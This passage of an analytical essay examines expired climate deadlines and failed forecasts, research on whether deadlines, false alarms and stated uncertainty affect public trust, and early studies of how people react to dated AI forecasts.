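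In *Apocalypse now?*, Rode and Fischbeck (2021) compared how scientists and non-scientists worded their predictions. About 81% of the scientists' predictions mentioned uncertainty, against fewer than half of the non-scientists'. Rode and Fischbeck also counted search results for each prediction and found fewer for those that mentioned uncertainty. The public was therefore most likely to see the least cautious forecasts. They suggest that media coverage may be "anti-uncertainty" rather than "anti-science".

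Fame could explain much of this. A prince gets more search results than a glaciologist regardless of what either says, and the non-scientists in this sample also hedged less. People who repeat a warning can also drop its caveats.

Rode and Fischbeck also point out that apocalyptic forecasts "are observed only in their failure", because nobody would be left to record a correct one. But this applies only to disasters that leave no witnesses. People would have survived to record an ice-free Arctic or a drowned city, so a failed forecast of either counts against the forecaster as any other failed forecast would.

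The sample also mixes event forecasts with action deadlines. Fischbeck said in the announcement that all the expired forecasts were wrong. But Rode's examples include Prince Charles, now King Charles III, who warned of ecosystem collapse if people failed to act. In March 2009 Charles said the world had less than 100 months to change its behaviour before it risked catastrophic climate change. In 2015 he gave it 35 years, and in 2019 he said the next 18 months would decide the matter. He did not forecast a collapse in 2017, when the 100 months ran out, though critics can fairly blame him for announcing several last chances.

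The researchers describe separating scientists from non-scientists in their data but mention no category for conditional warnings. The 48 expired predictions therefore include an unknown number of missed deadlines, so calling all 48 failures overstates the result.

### Eight warnings in their original words

Five of the eight warnings below set a deadline for action. These are famous cases, so they are not a basis for estimating the proportion among the other 71 or so statements a researcher might collect.

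| Warning | Original wording | Kind | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noel Brown, UN Environment Programme, 1989 | Seas could wipe out nations "if the global warming trend is not reversed by the year 2000" (a reporter's paraphrase) | Action deadline | Missed, and widely misquoted |
| IPCC, 2007 | The likelihood of Himalayan glaciers "disappearing by the year 2035 and perhaps sooner is very high" | Event forecast | False; the panel withdrew it in 2010 |
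| Andrew Simms and the New Economics Foundation, 2008 | After 100 months "we could be beyond our climate's tipping point" | Action deadline | Missed; nobody can show that a tipping point passed |
| Al Gore, 2009 | A 75% chance that the Arctic in some summer months "could be completely ice-free" within five to seven years | Event forecast | False, and sometimes misquoted |
| Signs in Glacier National Park, around 2010 | "Computer models indicate the glaciers will all be gone by the year 2020" | Event forecast | False; the park changed the signs |
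| Christiana Figueres and co-authors, 2017 | The Paris goals become "almost unattainable" unless emissions start to fall by 2020 | Action deadline | Missed |
| Greta Thunberg, 2018 | Climate change will wipe out humanity "unless we stop using fossil fuels over the next ..." | Action deadline, second-hand | Missed, and widely misquoted |
| IPCC, 2018 | Net CO2 emissions need to fall about 45% from 2010 levels by 2030 | Benchmark that became an action deadline | Not yet due, but almost certain to fail |

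Scientific bodies issued two of the three false forecasts. The Himalayan date began with a glaciologist's remarks in a 1999 magazine article. The conservation group WWF repeated it in a 2005 report, which the IPCC cited. In its next sentence, the IPCC wrote that the glaciers would shrink from 500,000 to 100,000 square kilometres by 2035, although the Himalaya have well under 50,000 square kilometres of glaciers. Glaciologists traced those figures to a 1996 paper that gave them for all the world's ice outside the polar regions, and for the year 2350.

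In late 2009 the IPCC's chairman, Rajendra Pachauri, called an Indian government paper "voodoo science" after it cast doubt on the glaciers' rapid retreat. Two months later the IPCC conceded that its estimate was "poorly substantiated" and expressed regret. The glaciers are still shrinking. Researchers at a mountain institute in Kathmandu said in 2023 that the wider region could lose up to 80% of its glacier volume by 2100 if emissions stay high.

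Signs in Montana's Glacier National Park once said its glaciers would be gone by 2020. In 2003 two scientists modelled one basin in the park and found that its glaciers could vanish by 2030 if CO2 doubled. The ice then retreated faster than modelled, so government scientists brought the date forward to 2020. In 2017 they told the park that complete melting would take longer. The park lacked the money to change every sign at once and was still replacing them in January 2020. By then its glaciers had lost 39% of their area on average since 1966. According to the new text, the timing depends "on how and when we act". The 2020 date was wrong because the scientists had assumed that the fast melting they had observed would continue.

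Gore took his figure from Wieslaw Maslowski, the oceanographer whose sea-ice forecasts Gavin Schmidt had criticised for lacking a basis in physics. Maslowski told the Times that it was unclear to him how anyone had arrived at 75%, and that he would never estimate a likelihood "at anything as exact as this" (quoted in NZ Herald's *Scientists stunned after ex-Vice-President says Arctic could be ice-free in five years*). Gore's office replied that Maslowski had used the number as a ballpark figure in a conversation years earlier.

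A 75% forecast should fail one time in four, so a near miss would have been forgivable. But scientists call the Arctic ice-free when less than 1 million square kilometres of ice remain. The lowest summer minimum in the period Gore gave was more than three times that, at about 3.4 million in 2012.

### Deadlines that passed, and what people made of them

The campaigners behind "100 months" had worded their claim more carefully than its ticking clock suggested. According to *One Hundred Months* (2008), by the British think tank New Economics Foundation, after 100 months greenhouse gas concentrations would begin to exceed a point where it was "no longer likely" that people could avert potentially irreversible climate change. Carbon Brief's *Can we estimate the tipping point into irreversible climate change?* (2012) explains the calculation. The foundation took 400 parts per million of CO2 equivalent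 as the level above which the world would be unlikely to stay under 2°C of warming. It then calculated when the atmosphere would reach that level if emissions grew by 3.3% a year.

Most of the assumptions were open to question. Emissions of fossil CO2 in fact grew by less than 2% a year. But the campaigners were cautious about the extra CO2 that warming itself would release by 2100, using 19 parts per million, the lowest figure from 11 studies that ranged up to 200.

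The starting level was the biggest problem. The IPCC had put the 2005 concentration at about 455 parts per million for the long-lived gases alone, already past the threshold. Subtracting the cooling effect of aerosols and other influences brought it down to about 375, with a range of 311 to 435. If the true level was at the top of that range, the world had crossed the threshold before the 100-month campaign started. Joe Smith of the Open University, who signed the campaign's open letter in 2012, said he didn't think climate science "allows us to put a number on" when the world crosses such a threshold.

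The clock stopped on 1 December 2016. A few days later, Hulme (2016) wrote in *Deadline-ism* that the climate had "certainly" not passed a tipping point that week. That certainty is hard to justify, because he also wrote that nobody can know when such thresholds are reached. His stronger point was that people had already set new deadlines, including 2020, 2036 and, from Prince Charles, 2050.

When the countdown was over, Simms recalled in the New Weather Institute's *‘A cat in hell’s chance’* that "it all seemed so simple in 2008". He explained that the 100 months had been the time left before warming was no longer likely to stay below 2°C. The institute added that leading climate scientists now expected the world to miss that target. If they are right, the campaign's general fear was justified, but that would not show that anything changed in December 2016.

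The 2020 deadline in the 2017 Nature article passed in the same way. A RealClimate post arguing for the date described the West Antarctic ice sheet as probably already destabilised, so the deadline's supporters did not think the danger would begin in 2020.

The world emitted roughly 39 billion tonnes of CO2 in 2010, so meeting the 2030 benchmark of a 45% cut would mean emitting about 21 billion. Emissions for 2026 are about 43 billion tonnes. To reach the benchmark, they would have to fall by roughly 16% a year for four years. In 2020, during the pandemic, they fell by only about 5%.

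Readers mistook the deadline in Brown's 1989 warning for a forecast. The Associated Press reported that he gave governments ten years to deal with the greenhouse effect before it went beyond human control. Snopes' *Did UN Official Say Nations Would Vanish If Global Warming Not Reversed* (2019) confirmed that he had given the warning but found that many readers took it to mean that nations would be under water by 2000. The studies behind the warning looked as far ahead as 2100 and gave no ten-year limit, and Snopes could not trace that limit to any UN report.

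The Western Journal's *Flashback to 1989* quotes Brown as saying the sea would rise by up to three feet (0.91 metres). A year later, the IPCC's first report projected 0.31 to 1.1 metres by 2100 for high emissions, so his figure was within the mainstream. The Associated Press also reported that he forecast 1 to 7 degrees of warming within 30 years, which critics could have checked. If he meant Fahrenheit, the actual warming of about 1 degree was at the bottom of his range.

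Thunberg's post was further removed from its source. In January 2018 James Anderson, a Harvard chemist who had worked on the Arctic flights behind the 1992 ozone warning, called for an industrial transformation within five years. He also said there was essentially no chance that any permanent Arctic ice would remain after 2022. He was wrong about the ice, as more than 4 million square kilometres survived the summer of 2022. But Forbes's report of his talk did not include a prediction of human extinction. That claim seems to have come from the headline of a later article that Thunberg shared. She had deleted the post by March 2023, and people who had saved it then circulated it as a prediction that the world would end that year.

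### The lists of failed predictions

The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington that opposes most climate regulation, published the best-known list of old forecasts in September 2019, just before a worldwide climate strike. The Washington Free Beacon's *Decades of Failed Eco-Pocalypse Predictions* presented the list alongside Thunberg's appearance before a congressional committee the same week, which made it a reply to a new campaigner.

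The institute's text, reposted as *Doomsayers*, states that every apocalyptic prediction whose date had arrived had failed. Its first two entries, a 1967 forecast of famine by 1975 and a 1969 remark about pollution, do not concern the climate. The blogger Fabius Maximus (2018) also begins with famine and names Paul Ehrlich as the model for later doomsters. He counts a statement as a forecast only if it names both an event and a date. This rule is a good one, and it would remove several entries from the other lists.

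For example, it would remove a 2007 UN warning that the Daily Caller News Foundation lists as a "failed prediction". The UN warned that the world might have "as little as eight years left" to avoid a rise of 2°C or more. This meant that emissions up to 2015 could make 2°C unavoidable later, not that warming would reach 2°C by 2015. Whether those emissions did so is still an open question.

The Washington Free Beacon's *Top 10 Catastrophic Climate Predictions That Failed* includes a stronger case. In 1988, Hussein Shihab, a Maldives environment official, warned that the sea would cover his country within 30 years, but it did not. The list also includes a study for the Pentagon that describes European cities under water by 2020, but its two authors had set out to "imagine the unthinkable" and did not consider their scenario the most likely outcome.

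People still confuse scenarios with forecasts. When researchers dropped their highest emissions scenario, the host of Science Friday said it "forecasts" about 4°C of warming. According to Carbon Brief, Detlef van Vuuren, who leads a Dutch team of scenario modellers, briefly drew worldwide media attention after a social-media post by President Trump. This was probably because the scenario had been dropped.

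Gore's forecast has been used the longest as a political weapon. The Rush Limbaugh Show called it a "bold-faced lie" the day after the speech. A few days later, a National Review blog relayed a finding by Climate Depot, a website hostile to climate policy, that Maslowski had published a similar forecast on 2 December 2009. So some of Gore's critics conceded that he had a source.

Gore's critics had a better target in another speech, where he had said that the ice cap "may well be completely gone in 5 years". Snopes noted that he seemed to have left out the word "summer". Years later Alex Epstein, who runs a think tank that promotes fossil fuels, paired the 2009 quotation with a chart of winter ice, which has no bearing on a forecast about summer. PolitiFact corrected him and reported that Arctic sea ice had declined by an average of 12.6% a decade since 1980. But it gave the date of Gore's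 forecast as 2013, and the five to seven years he gave in December 2009 end between late 2014 and late 2016.

Trump cited Brown's warning in September 2025, when he told the UN General Assembly that a UN official had said in 1989 that global warming could wipe entire nations off the map within a decade. "Not happening," he said. His version left out Brown's condition and treated the deadline for action as the date of the disaster.

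Such lists cannot show how often climate warnings fail, because their compilers left out the ones that came true. But the institute rightly complains that the media report wild predictions eagerly and seldom return to them when they fail. If newspapers had gone back to "100 months" in 2016 or to Gore's forecast in 2014, opponents of climate policy would have been less alone in pointing out the failures.

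### The 1.5°C limit in 2026

The year 2024 was 1.53°C warmer than the pre-industrial baseline, according to *Reassessing the carbon budget and net zero narrative* (Lowe, 2025). One year above 1.5°C does not break a limit on long-term warming. Piers Forster and colleagues estimate that human-caused warming was 1.36°C in 2024 and is rising by 0.27°C per decade. At that rate, it would reach 1.5°C around 2030.

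In 2018 the IPCC gave a range of 2030 to 2052 for warming to reach 1.5°C, and Myles Allen's best estimate was about 2040. The early end of that range now looks most likely. Campaigners who said in 2018 that 12 years remained before 1.5°C were therefore closer than the scientists' central estimate, though they were wrong if they meant that catastrophe would follow immediately.

Estimates of the remaining carbon budget imply a similar year, as they have for most of the time since 2018. The table shows estimates for an even chance of staying under 1.5°C. The 2023 figure is from ACCR, an Australian shareholder group citing new research.

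| Estimate | Budget (billion tonnes of CO2) | Counted from | Runs out at the emissions of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC, 2018 | 580 | Start of 2018 | Late 2031 |
| IPCC, 2021 | 460 | Start of 2021 | Mid-2032 |
| ACCR | 250 | Start of 2023 | End of 2028 |
| Global Carbon Project, 2025 | 170 | Start of 2026 | Around the start of 2030 |

Between 2021 and 2023 the remaining carbon budget fell by 210 billion tonnes, but people emitted only about 84 billion. Most of the drop came from scientific revisions, including better estimates of the effect of gases other than CO2. The estimated date when the budget runs out has moved by less than four years in either direction, which is hard to reconcile with the charge that campaigners postpone the deadline whenever it arrives.

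At the UN climate summit in Belém in late 2025, governments again resolved to pursue the 1.5°C limit but formally acknowledged for the first time that the world might temporarily exceed it, and said that any overshoot should be small and short. Sundvor (2026) writes in *10 Years after the Paris Agreement*, a report on an expert workshop in Brussels, that limiting warming to 1.5°C without overshoot is "no longer attainable" and that even the most ambitious current pathways have an even chance of peaking at about 1.7°C. The report is subtitled "Keeping 1.5°C in reach", but "in reach" now means getting back to 1.5°C by 2100.

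Some experts stopped believing that warming could be kept below 1.5°C before they would say so publicly. In a briefing transcribed by Carbon Independent, a speaker said he knew no scientist, "if you take them away from the microphone", who still thought the target was viable. Hansen had noticed the same gap between public and private statements about ice sheets. The reticence about 1.5°C may have had a different motive, since experts who call a target unreachable can seem to be excusing governments that failed to pursue it.

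The new plan also has deadlines. Sundvor's benchmarks are a cut of roughly 60% in all greenhouse gas emissions from 2019 levels by 2035, and net-zero CO2 between 2050 and 2060. After that, people would have to remove more CO2 than they emit for decades. The UK government's *Global consequences of climate overshoot pathways*, a study of exceeding 1.5°C and returning by 2100, rates the feasibility of doing this on the required scale as highly uncertain.

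Temperature rises almost in proportion to total CO2 emissions. The IPCC's best estimate is 0.45°C for every 1,000 billion tonnes, so cooling the planet from 1.7°C to 1.5°C means removing about 440 billion tonnes, or ten years of present emissions. People now remove about 2 billion tonnes a year, nearly all of it by planting and managing forests. At the £200 a tonne that Allen used in 2019, removing 440 billion tonnes would cost about £88 trillion.

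## What studies show about deadlines, false alarms and trust

Asayama and colleagues suggested that people might stop believing climate scientists if a deadline passed without a disaster. Sou thought that deadlines get work done and that missing one does little harm. Neither side tested its argument, but psychologists, economists and weather researchers have tested parts of both arguments, mostly with climate messages and tornado warnings.

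### Do deadlines and alarm move people to act?

Patrice Kohl of the University of Central Florida and Neil Stenhouse tested the "12 years" message. They randomly assigned more than 1,000 people from an online panel to read a news article that gave a climate deadline, an article that mentioned the deadline and then refuted it, or nothing. According to the university's *Deadlines May Be Effective in Building Support for Climate Change Action*, compared with people who read nothing, readers of the deadline article saw climate change as more severe, were more supportive of political action, and felt more able to do something about the problem, both alone and with others. Kohl found no sign of the despair that critics had expected.

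The comparison group is a weakness, because any article about climate change might have raised concern. The article that refuted the deadline partly addresses this. Its readers also felt more capable, but their support for political action was not significantly higher than the comparison group's. However, a significant result for one article and a non-significant result for the other do not show that their effects differ. Only a direct comparison of the two articles could isolate the deadline's effect. The experiment also measured opinions shortly after reading, and its deadline was still years away.

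A deadline can be worded as a countdown ("twelve years left") or a date ("by 2030"), and the wording can change how near it feels. *Temporal Frames of Environmental Threats* (Tetik and Faro, 2025) compared the two forms. Some participants were told that the Amazon rainforest would become a savannah by 2064, and others that this would happen in 41 years. On a scale from 1 (very short) to 7 (very long), participants rated the wait 2.46 on average when given the date and 2.17 when given the countdown. The difference nearly disappeared for harmless events, such as a healthy bear population in 40 years. For good news about money, the countdown made the wait feel longer than the date did.

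They also ran a field test with a news app, which sent 23,035 users a notification that drought would displace 700 million people, either "by 2030" or "in 7 years". Of the users sent the countdown, 2.5% clicked, against 1.9% of those sent the date. Faro's summary, London Business School's *What people need to hear to grasp urgency of climate change*, gives about 20,000 readers and 25% higher engagement, a little less than the conference figures imply. In another experiment, 295 people chose which of two charities would receive $100. When they read how many years the Andean bear had left, 54% chose the bear's charity, against 41% when they read the year it would go extinct.

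That last result is less useful to campaigners than it looks, because participants had to choose between bears and sea turtles, and the countdown may have moved money from one animal to the other without adding any. Countdowns also go out of date: "within 12 years" is wrong a year later. That may be one reason 93% of the climate news articles Tetik and Faro examined used a calendar year. Their work has since appeared in the Journal of Consumer Research, according to King's College London's *Is that the time* (2026). If their findings carry over to AI, *AI 2027* was a less frightening title in 2025 than "Two Years Left" would have been.

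The largest climate experiment tested the effect of alarming people without giving them a deadline. Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, compared 11 messages and exercises proposed by experts among 59,440 participants in 63 countries. One exercise presented bleak facts about climate impacts to stir negative emotions. Another made climate change feel close in place and time. The comparison group read a passage of literature. The researchers measured four outcomes separately.

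| Outcome | Most effective approach | Change against the comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in climate change (0 to 100) | Making climate change feel close | Up 2.3 points |
| Support for climate policy (0 to 100) | Writing a letter to someone in a future generation | Up 2.6 points |
| Willingness to share climate information online | Bleak facts | Up 12.1% |
| Pages of a tree-planting task (0 to 8) | None | No gain |

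The tree-planting task was the only one that required effort from participants. They searched through numbers for certain combinations of digits, and each page they finished paid for a real tree. Four of the approaches seemed to reduce planting, including bleak facts and making climate change feel close. Fatigue may be part of the reason, since those four also took the longest. When the researchers adjusted for time, five approaches increased planting, but bleak facts and making climate change feel close were not among them.

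Bleak facts reduced support for climate policy among participants with low to moderate belief in climate change. Average belief was already about 86 out of 100, which left little room for it to rise, and many of the national samples did not match their populations. Even so, bleak facts made people much more willing to post about the climate but no more willing to work for it, which should worry anyone who judges a warning by the attention it gets.

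According to one psychological theory, frightened people act when they believe they can remove the danger, and otherwise manage the fear itself, for instance by denying the threat. Climate change is a hard case because one person's efforts make almost no difference. Palosaari, Herne and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of fear on donations to climate change mitigation*, tested the theory on a representative online sample of 1,517 US citizens. Some saw threatening pictures of climate change and wrote about the threat, while others saw neutral pictures and wrote what they knew about the subject. Half of each group also learned how effective a climate organisation was. Everyone then decided how much to donate.

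The threatening material changed how afraid people felt, but had no significant effect on donations, with or without the information about effectiveness. Political identity made no significant difference either. The team had registered its design in advance, and the journal had agreed to publish the results whatever they were, which matters because journals in this field have tended to publish studies in which fear worked. The neutral group was also thinking about climate change, so the experiment tested what fear adds, not whether climate messages work at all.

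A related idea is to make future victims feel real. In the 63-country experiment, writing to a member of a future generation raised policy support at nearly every level of prior belief. Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026) instead had 1,654 US parents read an AI-written letter from the future, presented as coming from either a stranger or their own future child. Both kinds of letter increased concern for future generations compared with a factual report, but had no detectable effect on policy support or donations. Writing a letter may engage people more than reading one. The parents' comparison group had also read about the climate, whereas the 63-country experiment's comparison group had read literature.

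Larger surveys suggest that a lack of urgency is not the main obstacle to climate policy. *Emphasizing urgency of climate change is insufficient to increase policy support* (Fesenfeld, 2021) reports experiments with 9,911 eligible voters in Germany and the United States. People who saw climate change as urgent were more likely to support low-cost policies, but stressing the urgency was not enough to build support for ambitious ones. Fesenfeld's co-author Adrian Rinscheid told Scimex, in *The urgency of the climate crisis is not convincing us*, that they had initially hoped urgency might make citizens accept quick and bold policies.

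Stefanie Stantcheva and her co-authors surveyed 40,000 people in 20 countries and showed some of them videos. Videos about how climate policies work increased support for them, while videos that only described the effects of climate change did not. People cared whether a policy would cut emissions, what it would cost them and whether it would hurt poor households.

These findings fit with Kohl's if people support "political action" more readily than a particular tax. A deadline can probably make people rank climate change higher among their concerns. None of these experiments shows that a deadline persuades people to pay for anything, and none can show how one affects activists or ministers, who used "12 years" most.

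### Do false alarms reduce trust?

The best evidence on false alarms comes from tornado warnings, because the US National Weather Service issues many of them and, on average, 75% are false alarms.

Simmons and Sutter (2009) found, in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, that US tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 killed and injured more people in places where a larger share of recent warnings had been false. They used a regression model to allow for other influences on casualties. A typical increase in the false-alarm rate (one standard deviation) raised expected deaths by 12% to 29% and expected injuries by 14% to 32%.

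Forecasters can reduce false alarms by waiting for stronger evidence, but then they miss more tornadoes and give people less time. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* reported that forecasters had raised their threshold for warnings, and Simmons saw merit in the change. Brysse and colleagues described the same choice between false alarms and missed effects in climate science. Simmons and Sutter estimated that false alarms and short notice did about equal harm, so neither raising nor lowering the threshold for tornado warnings would clearly have saved lives.

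Ten years later, *Cry Wolf Effect* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) used four surveys of 4,162 residents of the southeastern United States and reached almost the opposite conclusion. Neither the number of warnings in a person's county nor the share that had been false predicted whether that person took protective action. Residents thought the warnings were more accurate than they were, and their impressions of the false-alarm rate were unrelated to the actual rate. People who believed false alarms were common were more likely to take shelter.

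Simmons and Sutter counted deaths, so their data don't depend on people's memories, but places with many false alarms may differ from other places in ways their model missed. Lim and colleagues asked people what they do, and people often describe themselves as more careful than they are. Residents who follow the weather closely may also notice more false alarms and take more precautions, which would explain the strange result even if false alarms don't help.

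Other research supports each side. *False Alarms and Missed Events* (Joseph Ripberger and colleagues, 2015) used a large regional survey and found that people who thought tornado warnings were inaccurate trusted the weather service less and were less inclined to respond to the next warning. Missed tornadoes hurt trust as well as false alarms, so an agency cannot protect its reputation by staying quiet. By contrast, hurricane researchers Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter studied South Carolina after two evacuations in the summer of 1996, both for storms that struck North Carolina instead. They found that the first false alarm had little influence on what residents did the second time.

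A laboratory experiment avoids some of these difficulties because the researchers control the false alarms. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015), participants decided each night whether to salt a town's roads against ice. Salting cost money, and leaving the roads untreated on a freezing night brought a large penalty. A computerised adviser recommended when to salt, and it gave some groups more false alarms than others. People who had seen many more false alarms followed the advice less often and made worse decisions. This cry-wolf effect was significant but moderate among the 354 participants, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests*.

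A slightly lower false-alarm rate made no significant difference. Telling players the probability of freezing improved their decisions and their willingness to follow the advice. The game is artificial, since players learned each morning whether the adviser had been right. But it suggests that the false-alarm effect is real, that it takes many false alarms to produce, and that forecasters can offset some of it by stating the probability.

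### Climate scientists after the 2009 emails

In November 2009 someone published more than 1,000 emails stolen from climate researchers at the University of East Anglia. Critics claimed the emails showed scientists manipulating data. Several inquiries found no fraud, but the episode let survey researchers study sudden damage to scientists' reputations.

Anthony Leiserowitz and colleagues (2013), in *Climategate, Public Opinion, and the Loss of Trust*, compared national US surveys from autumn 2008 and the turn of 2010. The share of Americans who thought global warming was happening fell from 71% to 57%, and trust in scientists also fell. Leiserowitz and colleagues concluded that the Climategate emails had contributed, and that the recession, a new administration, less news coverage and unusual weather might have too. The loss of trust was mainly among political conservatives and people with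 strongly individualist views. Americans as a whole still trusted scientists more than any other source of information about global warming. By June 2010, the share who thought it was happening had recovered to 61%.

A leak that seems to show dishonesty is different from a failed forecast. The closest thing to a failed date in those months was the IPCC's claim that the Himalayan glaciers could vanish by 2035, and the second survey ended before the panel admitted that mistake. But the survey does show that people who already disliked climate policy lost the most trust after a scandal in climate science. Critics would expect this, and it also makes the overall loss look smaller.

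A survey of 71,922 people in 68 countries, conducted in 2022 and 2023, found fairly high trust in climate scientists. Viktoria Cologna, Niels Mede and colleagues published the overall results in *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries* (2025). Average trust in scientists was 3.62 on a scale from 1 to 5, and no country had low trust overall. Omid Ghasemi and colleagues used the same survey and found an average of about 3.5 for climate scientists. In most countries, people trusted climate scientists slightly less than other scientists, and the gap was bigger among those on the political right.

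By the time of that survey, most of the 79 predictions that Rode and Fischbeck collected had expired, so decades of failed predictions had not destroyed public trust. Trust might still have been higher without the failures, and nobody asked the same people before and after each date. It is also unclear how many respondents had heard of any of the predictions.

Neither these surveys nor the experiments on deadlines isolate the effect of a climate deadline passing, so the prediction by Asayama and colleagues remains untested. In a simple test, researchers could tell half the participants about a real deadline that has passed, such as the 100 months that ended in 2016, and then show everyone the same new warning. They could also vary whether the deadline came from a scientist, a campaigner or a prince, to see whether scientists lose trust over other people's predictions.

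### Does admitting uncertainty cost credibility?

A forecaster worried about false alarms can give a range of dates instead of one. Whether a range reduces trust seems to depend on the kind of uncertainty. Howe, MacInnis and colleagues (2019), in *Acknowledging uncertainty impacts public acceptance of climate scientists' predictions*, showed a national sample of nearly 1,200 Americans a prediction about sea-level rise. Some read only the most likely figure, while others also read a worst case, or both a worst and a best case.

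Giving both ends of the range increased trust in the scientists and acceptance of their message, but giving only the worst case did not. Half the sample then read an extra sentence, quoted by Stanford University (2019): "Storm surge could make the impacts of sea level rise worse in unpredictable ways." Adding this sentence removed the benefit of giving the range. *Can acknowledging uncertainty make scientists more persuasive* concludes that scientists should stop treating uncertainty as a single thing that either helps or hurts them.

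The extra sentence closely resembles the IPCC's 2007 caveat about ice flow, so that caveat may have reduced the trust people gained from the panel's sea-level range. Leaving it out would have been worse, because the ice turned out to matter. The experiment measured what persuades people on first reading, so it couldn't show whether scientists gain trust when they later prove right.

Other research has found that people notice when a source admits uncertainty, but trust the numbers and the source only a little less. For *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues (2020) ran five experiments with 5,780 people, one of them on the BBC News website. Vague verbal statements caused most of the drop in trust, and numerical ranges caused almost none.

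Climate forecasts usually fix the year and give a range of outcomes, such as how much the world might warm by 2060. In a 2015 study, Timothy Ballard and Stephan Lewandowsky instead fixed the outcome and gave a range of years, as in "warming will reach 2°C between 2045 and 2075". Participants who read the second form judged climate change more serious and were more supportive of government action, although both forms carried the same information. AI timelines already take the second form, but it presents the outcome as certain, which is reasonable for continued warming but much less so for AGI, let alone for a catastrophe.

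The choice of verb can also mislead. In *It can become 5 °C warmer* (2018), the Norwegian psychologist Karl Halvor Teigen and his colleagues ran five experiments in which they showed participants projections from climate models. When asked what "can" happen, people tended to pick the highest value in the distribution, however improbable it was. Yet they also thought that an outcome that "can" happen had a substantial chance of happening. If a scientist uses "can" for the far end of a range, the public may therefore think the outcome could well happen. Coxon's "could kill us all" is open to the same misunderstanding, though some readers will have taken it exactly as he meant it.

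Hohle and Teigen found in 2015 that people treat two successive forecasts as a trend and expect the next to move in the same direction. A forecaster who moves a date from 2028 to 2031 for good reasons may therefore lead readers to expect 2034 next. But if the forecast is good, the next revision should be as likely to move the date earlier as later.

These experiments could not measure whether stating uncertainty makes people less likely to notice a message, because participants had to read all of it. Rode and Fischbeck found that hedged climate predictions got less attention online. A range may therefore reach fewer people, even if those who see it trust it more.

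### Experiments on the arrival date of advanced AI

In March 2024 the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested whether people worry more about AI when given an earlier date for it. They randomly assigned 2,440 US adults to four groups. Three groups read that experts expected "transformative AI" to replace workers in many professions, from software engineers to nurses, by 2026, 2030 or 2060, depending on the group. The fourth group received no date. Participants then estimated when machines would take over their own jobs and other people's, rated their worry, and gave their views on job retraining, limits on automation and a universal basic income.

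According to the abstract of UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug* (2025), the earlier dates generally did not increase worry about job loss or support for any of the policies. Taken together, the three groups given dates were somewhat more worried about unemployment than the group given none, but no more supportive of the policies. The university's news release, *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), says in one place that shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious, and in another that only the 2060 forecast significantly raised worry. The researchers suggested that people may have found 2060 more believable than an imminent date.

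If that explanation is right, people may dismiss a warning that names an early year at once, before that year arrives. But Menon and Zhang asked about jobs, and people who are unconcerned about automation might still react to a dated warning of extinction. Many more people have also used capable AI systems since March 2024, so an early date may be easier to believe now. The size of a comparable effect in 2026 is unknown.

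Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza (2025) asked 1,026 people in Sweden which AI developments they expected. Of these, 82.6% expected AI to bring medical breakthroughs and 40.9% expected mass unemployment, but only 28.4% expected AGI at all. Most people in such an audience would therefore take a warning that gives AGI a date primarily as a claim that AGI is coming.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) argues that talking to the public about extinction will not build the movement needed for strong AI policy. It concedes that the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement, which McKibben signed, got more public and media attention than similar efforts. The climate research supports part of the paper's argument, since alarm increased sharing more reliably than it increased effort. But that research does not show that concrete warnings about present harms would do better, because Stantcheva's videos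 succeeded by explaining solutions rather than by describing smaller problems.

The evidence is weaker for Marcus's complaint that dramatic predictions distract people from present harms. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) ran three experiments with 10,800 participants, who read headlines about AI catastrophe, its immediate harms or its benefits. Catastrophic headlines increased concern about catastrophe without reducing concern about immediate harms, which worried people more in every case. Ordinary readers seem able to worry about both, though headlines in a survey are mild exposure and the experiments didn't test whether politicians or journalists get distracted.

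### From tornado warnings to a single global warning

A resident of Alabama may hear dozens of tornado warnings over the years and learn within the hour whether each was right. Yet the residents Lim and colleagues surveyed had little idea how often the warnings were false. People may hear only a few climate deadlines or AI forecasts in a lifetime, from different speakers, and wait ten years to learn whether each was right. Any loss of trust is therefore more likely to come from a general impression that "they always say this" than from a careful count of wrong predictions.

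Acting on a climate or AI warning also takes much more money and effort than sheltering from a tornado. If three out of four tornado warnings are false, a warning still means about a one-in-four chance of a tornado somewhere in the area. Sheltering takes a few minutes, so it makes sense even for someone who remembers every false alarm. Listeners have better reason to ask about the speaker's record when the warning calls for rebuilding the energy system or halting AI development.

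A single missed forecast should reduce trust more when the forecaster was more confident. Suppose a listener thinks a forecaster is equally likely to be reliable or an alarmist, and that disasters predicted by alarmists happen only 2% of the time. The forecaster gives a 20% chance of disaster by a certain year, and no disaster happens. The chance of that was 80% if the forecaster is reliable and 98% if the forecaster is an alarmist, so the listener's belief that the forecaster is reliable should fall only from 50% to 45%. If the forecaster had said 90%, it should fall to 9%. Most people don't do this arithmetic, and many will hear both 20% and 90% as "it will happen". But the road-salting experiment suggests that stating the odds helps in practice.

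A tornado warning also comes from one agency, which takes the blame for its errors. Climate and AI warnings come from scientists, charities, company executives and celebrities, and the public may not distinguish between them. The IPCC could lose trust because of a campaigner's countdown, and a cautious AI researcher could lose it because of someone else's headline. Political opponents have a reason to encourage this confusion. The Competitive Enterprise Institute campaigns with old climate predictions, but nobody campaigns that way against the National Weather Service's tornado warnings.

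People can protect themselves from a tornado whatever their neighbours do, but one household can do almost nothing to reduce a global danger. If people do little after a missed climate deadline, they may have stopped trusting scientists, or they may still trust them but see no point in acting alone. Measuring only behaviour would not show which explanation is right.

Simmons and Sutter could compare places with many false alarms against places with few. A global warning leaves no comparison group that never heard it, so researchers would have to survey the same people before and after a well-known date passes. The year 2030 appears in more climate warnings than any other, and there is still time to run the first survey before then.

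## How dated AI forecasts have fared and been received

People put dates on AI long before anyone made a climate countdown. In 1965 the computer scientist Herbert Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, which had not happened by 1985. The best recent case to study is *AI 2027*, because its authors have explained most of their revisions in public and graded their own predictions.

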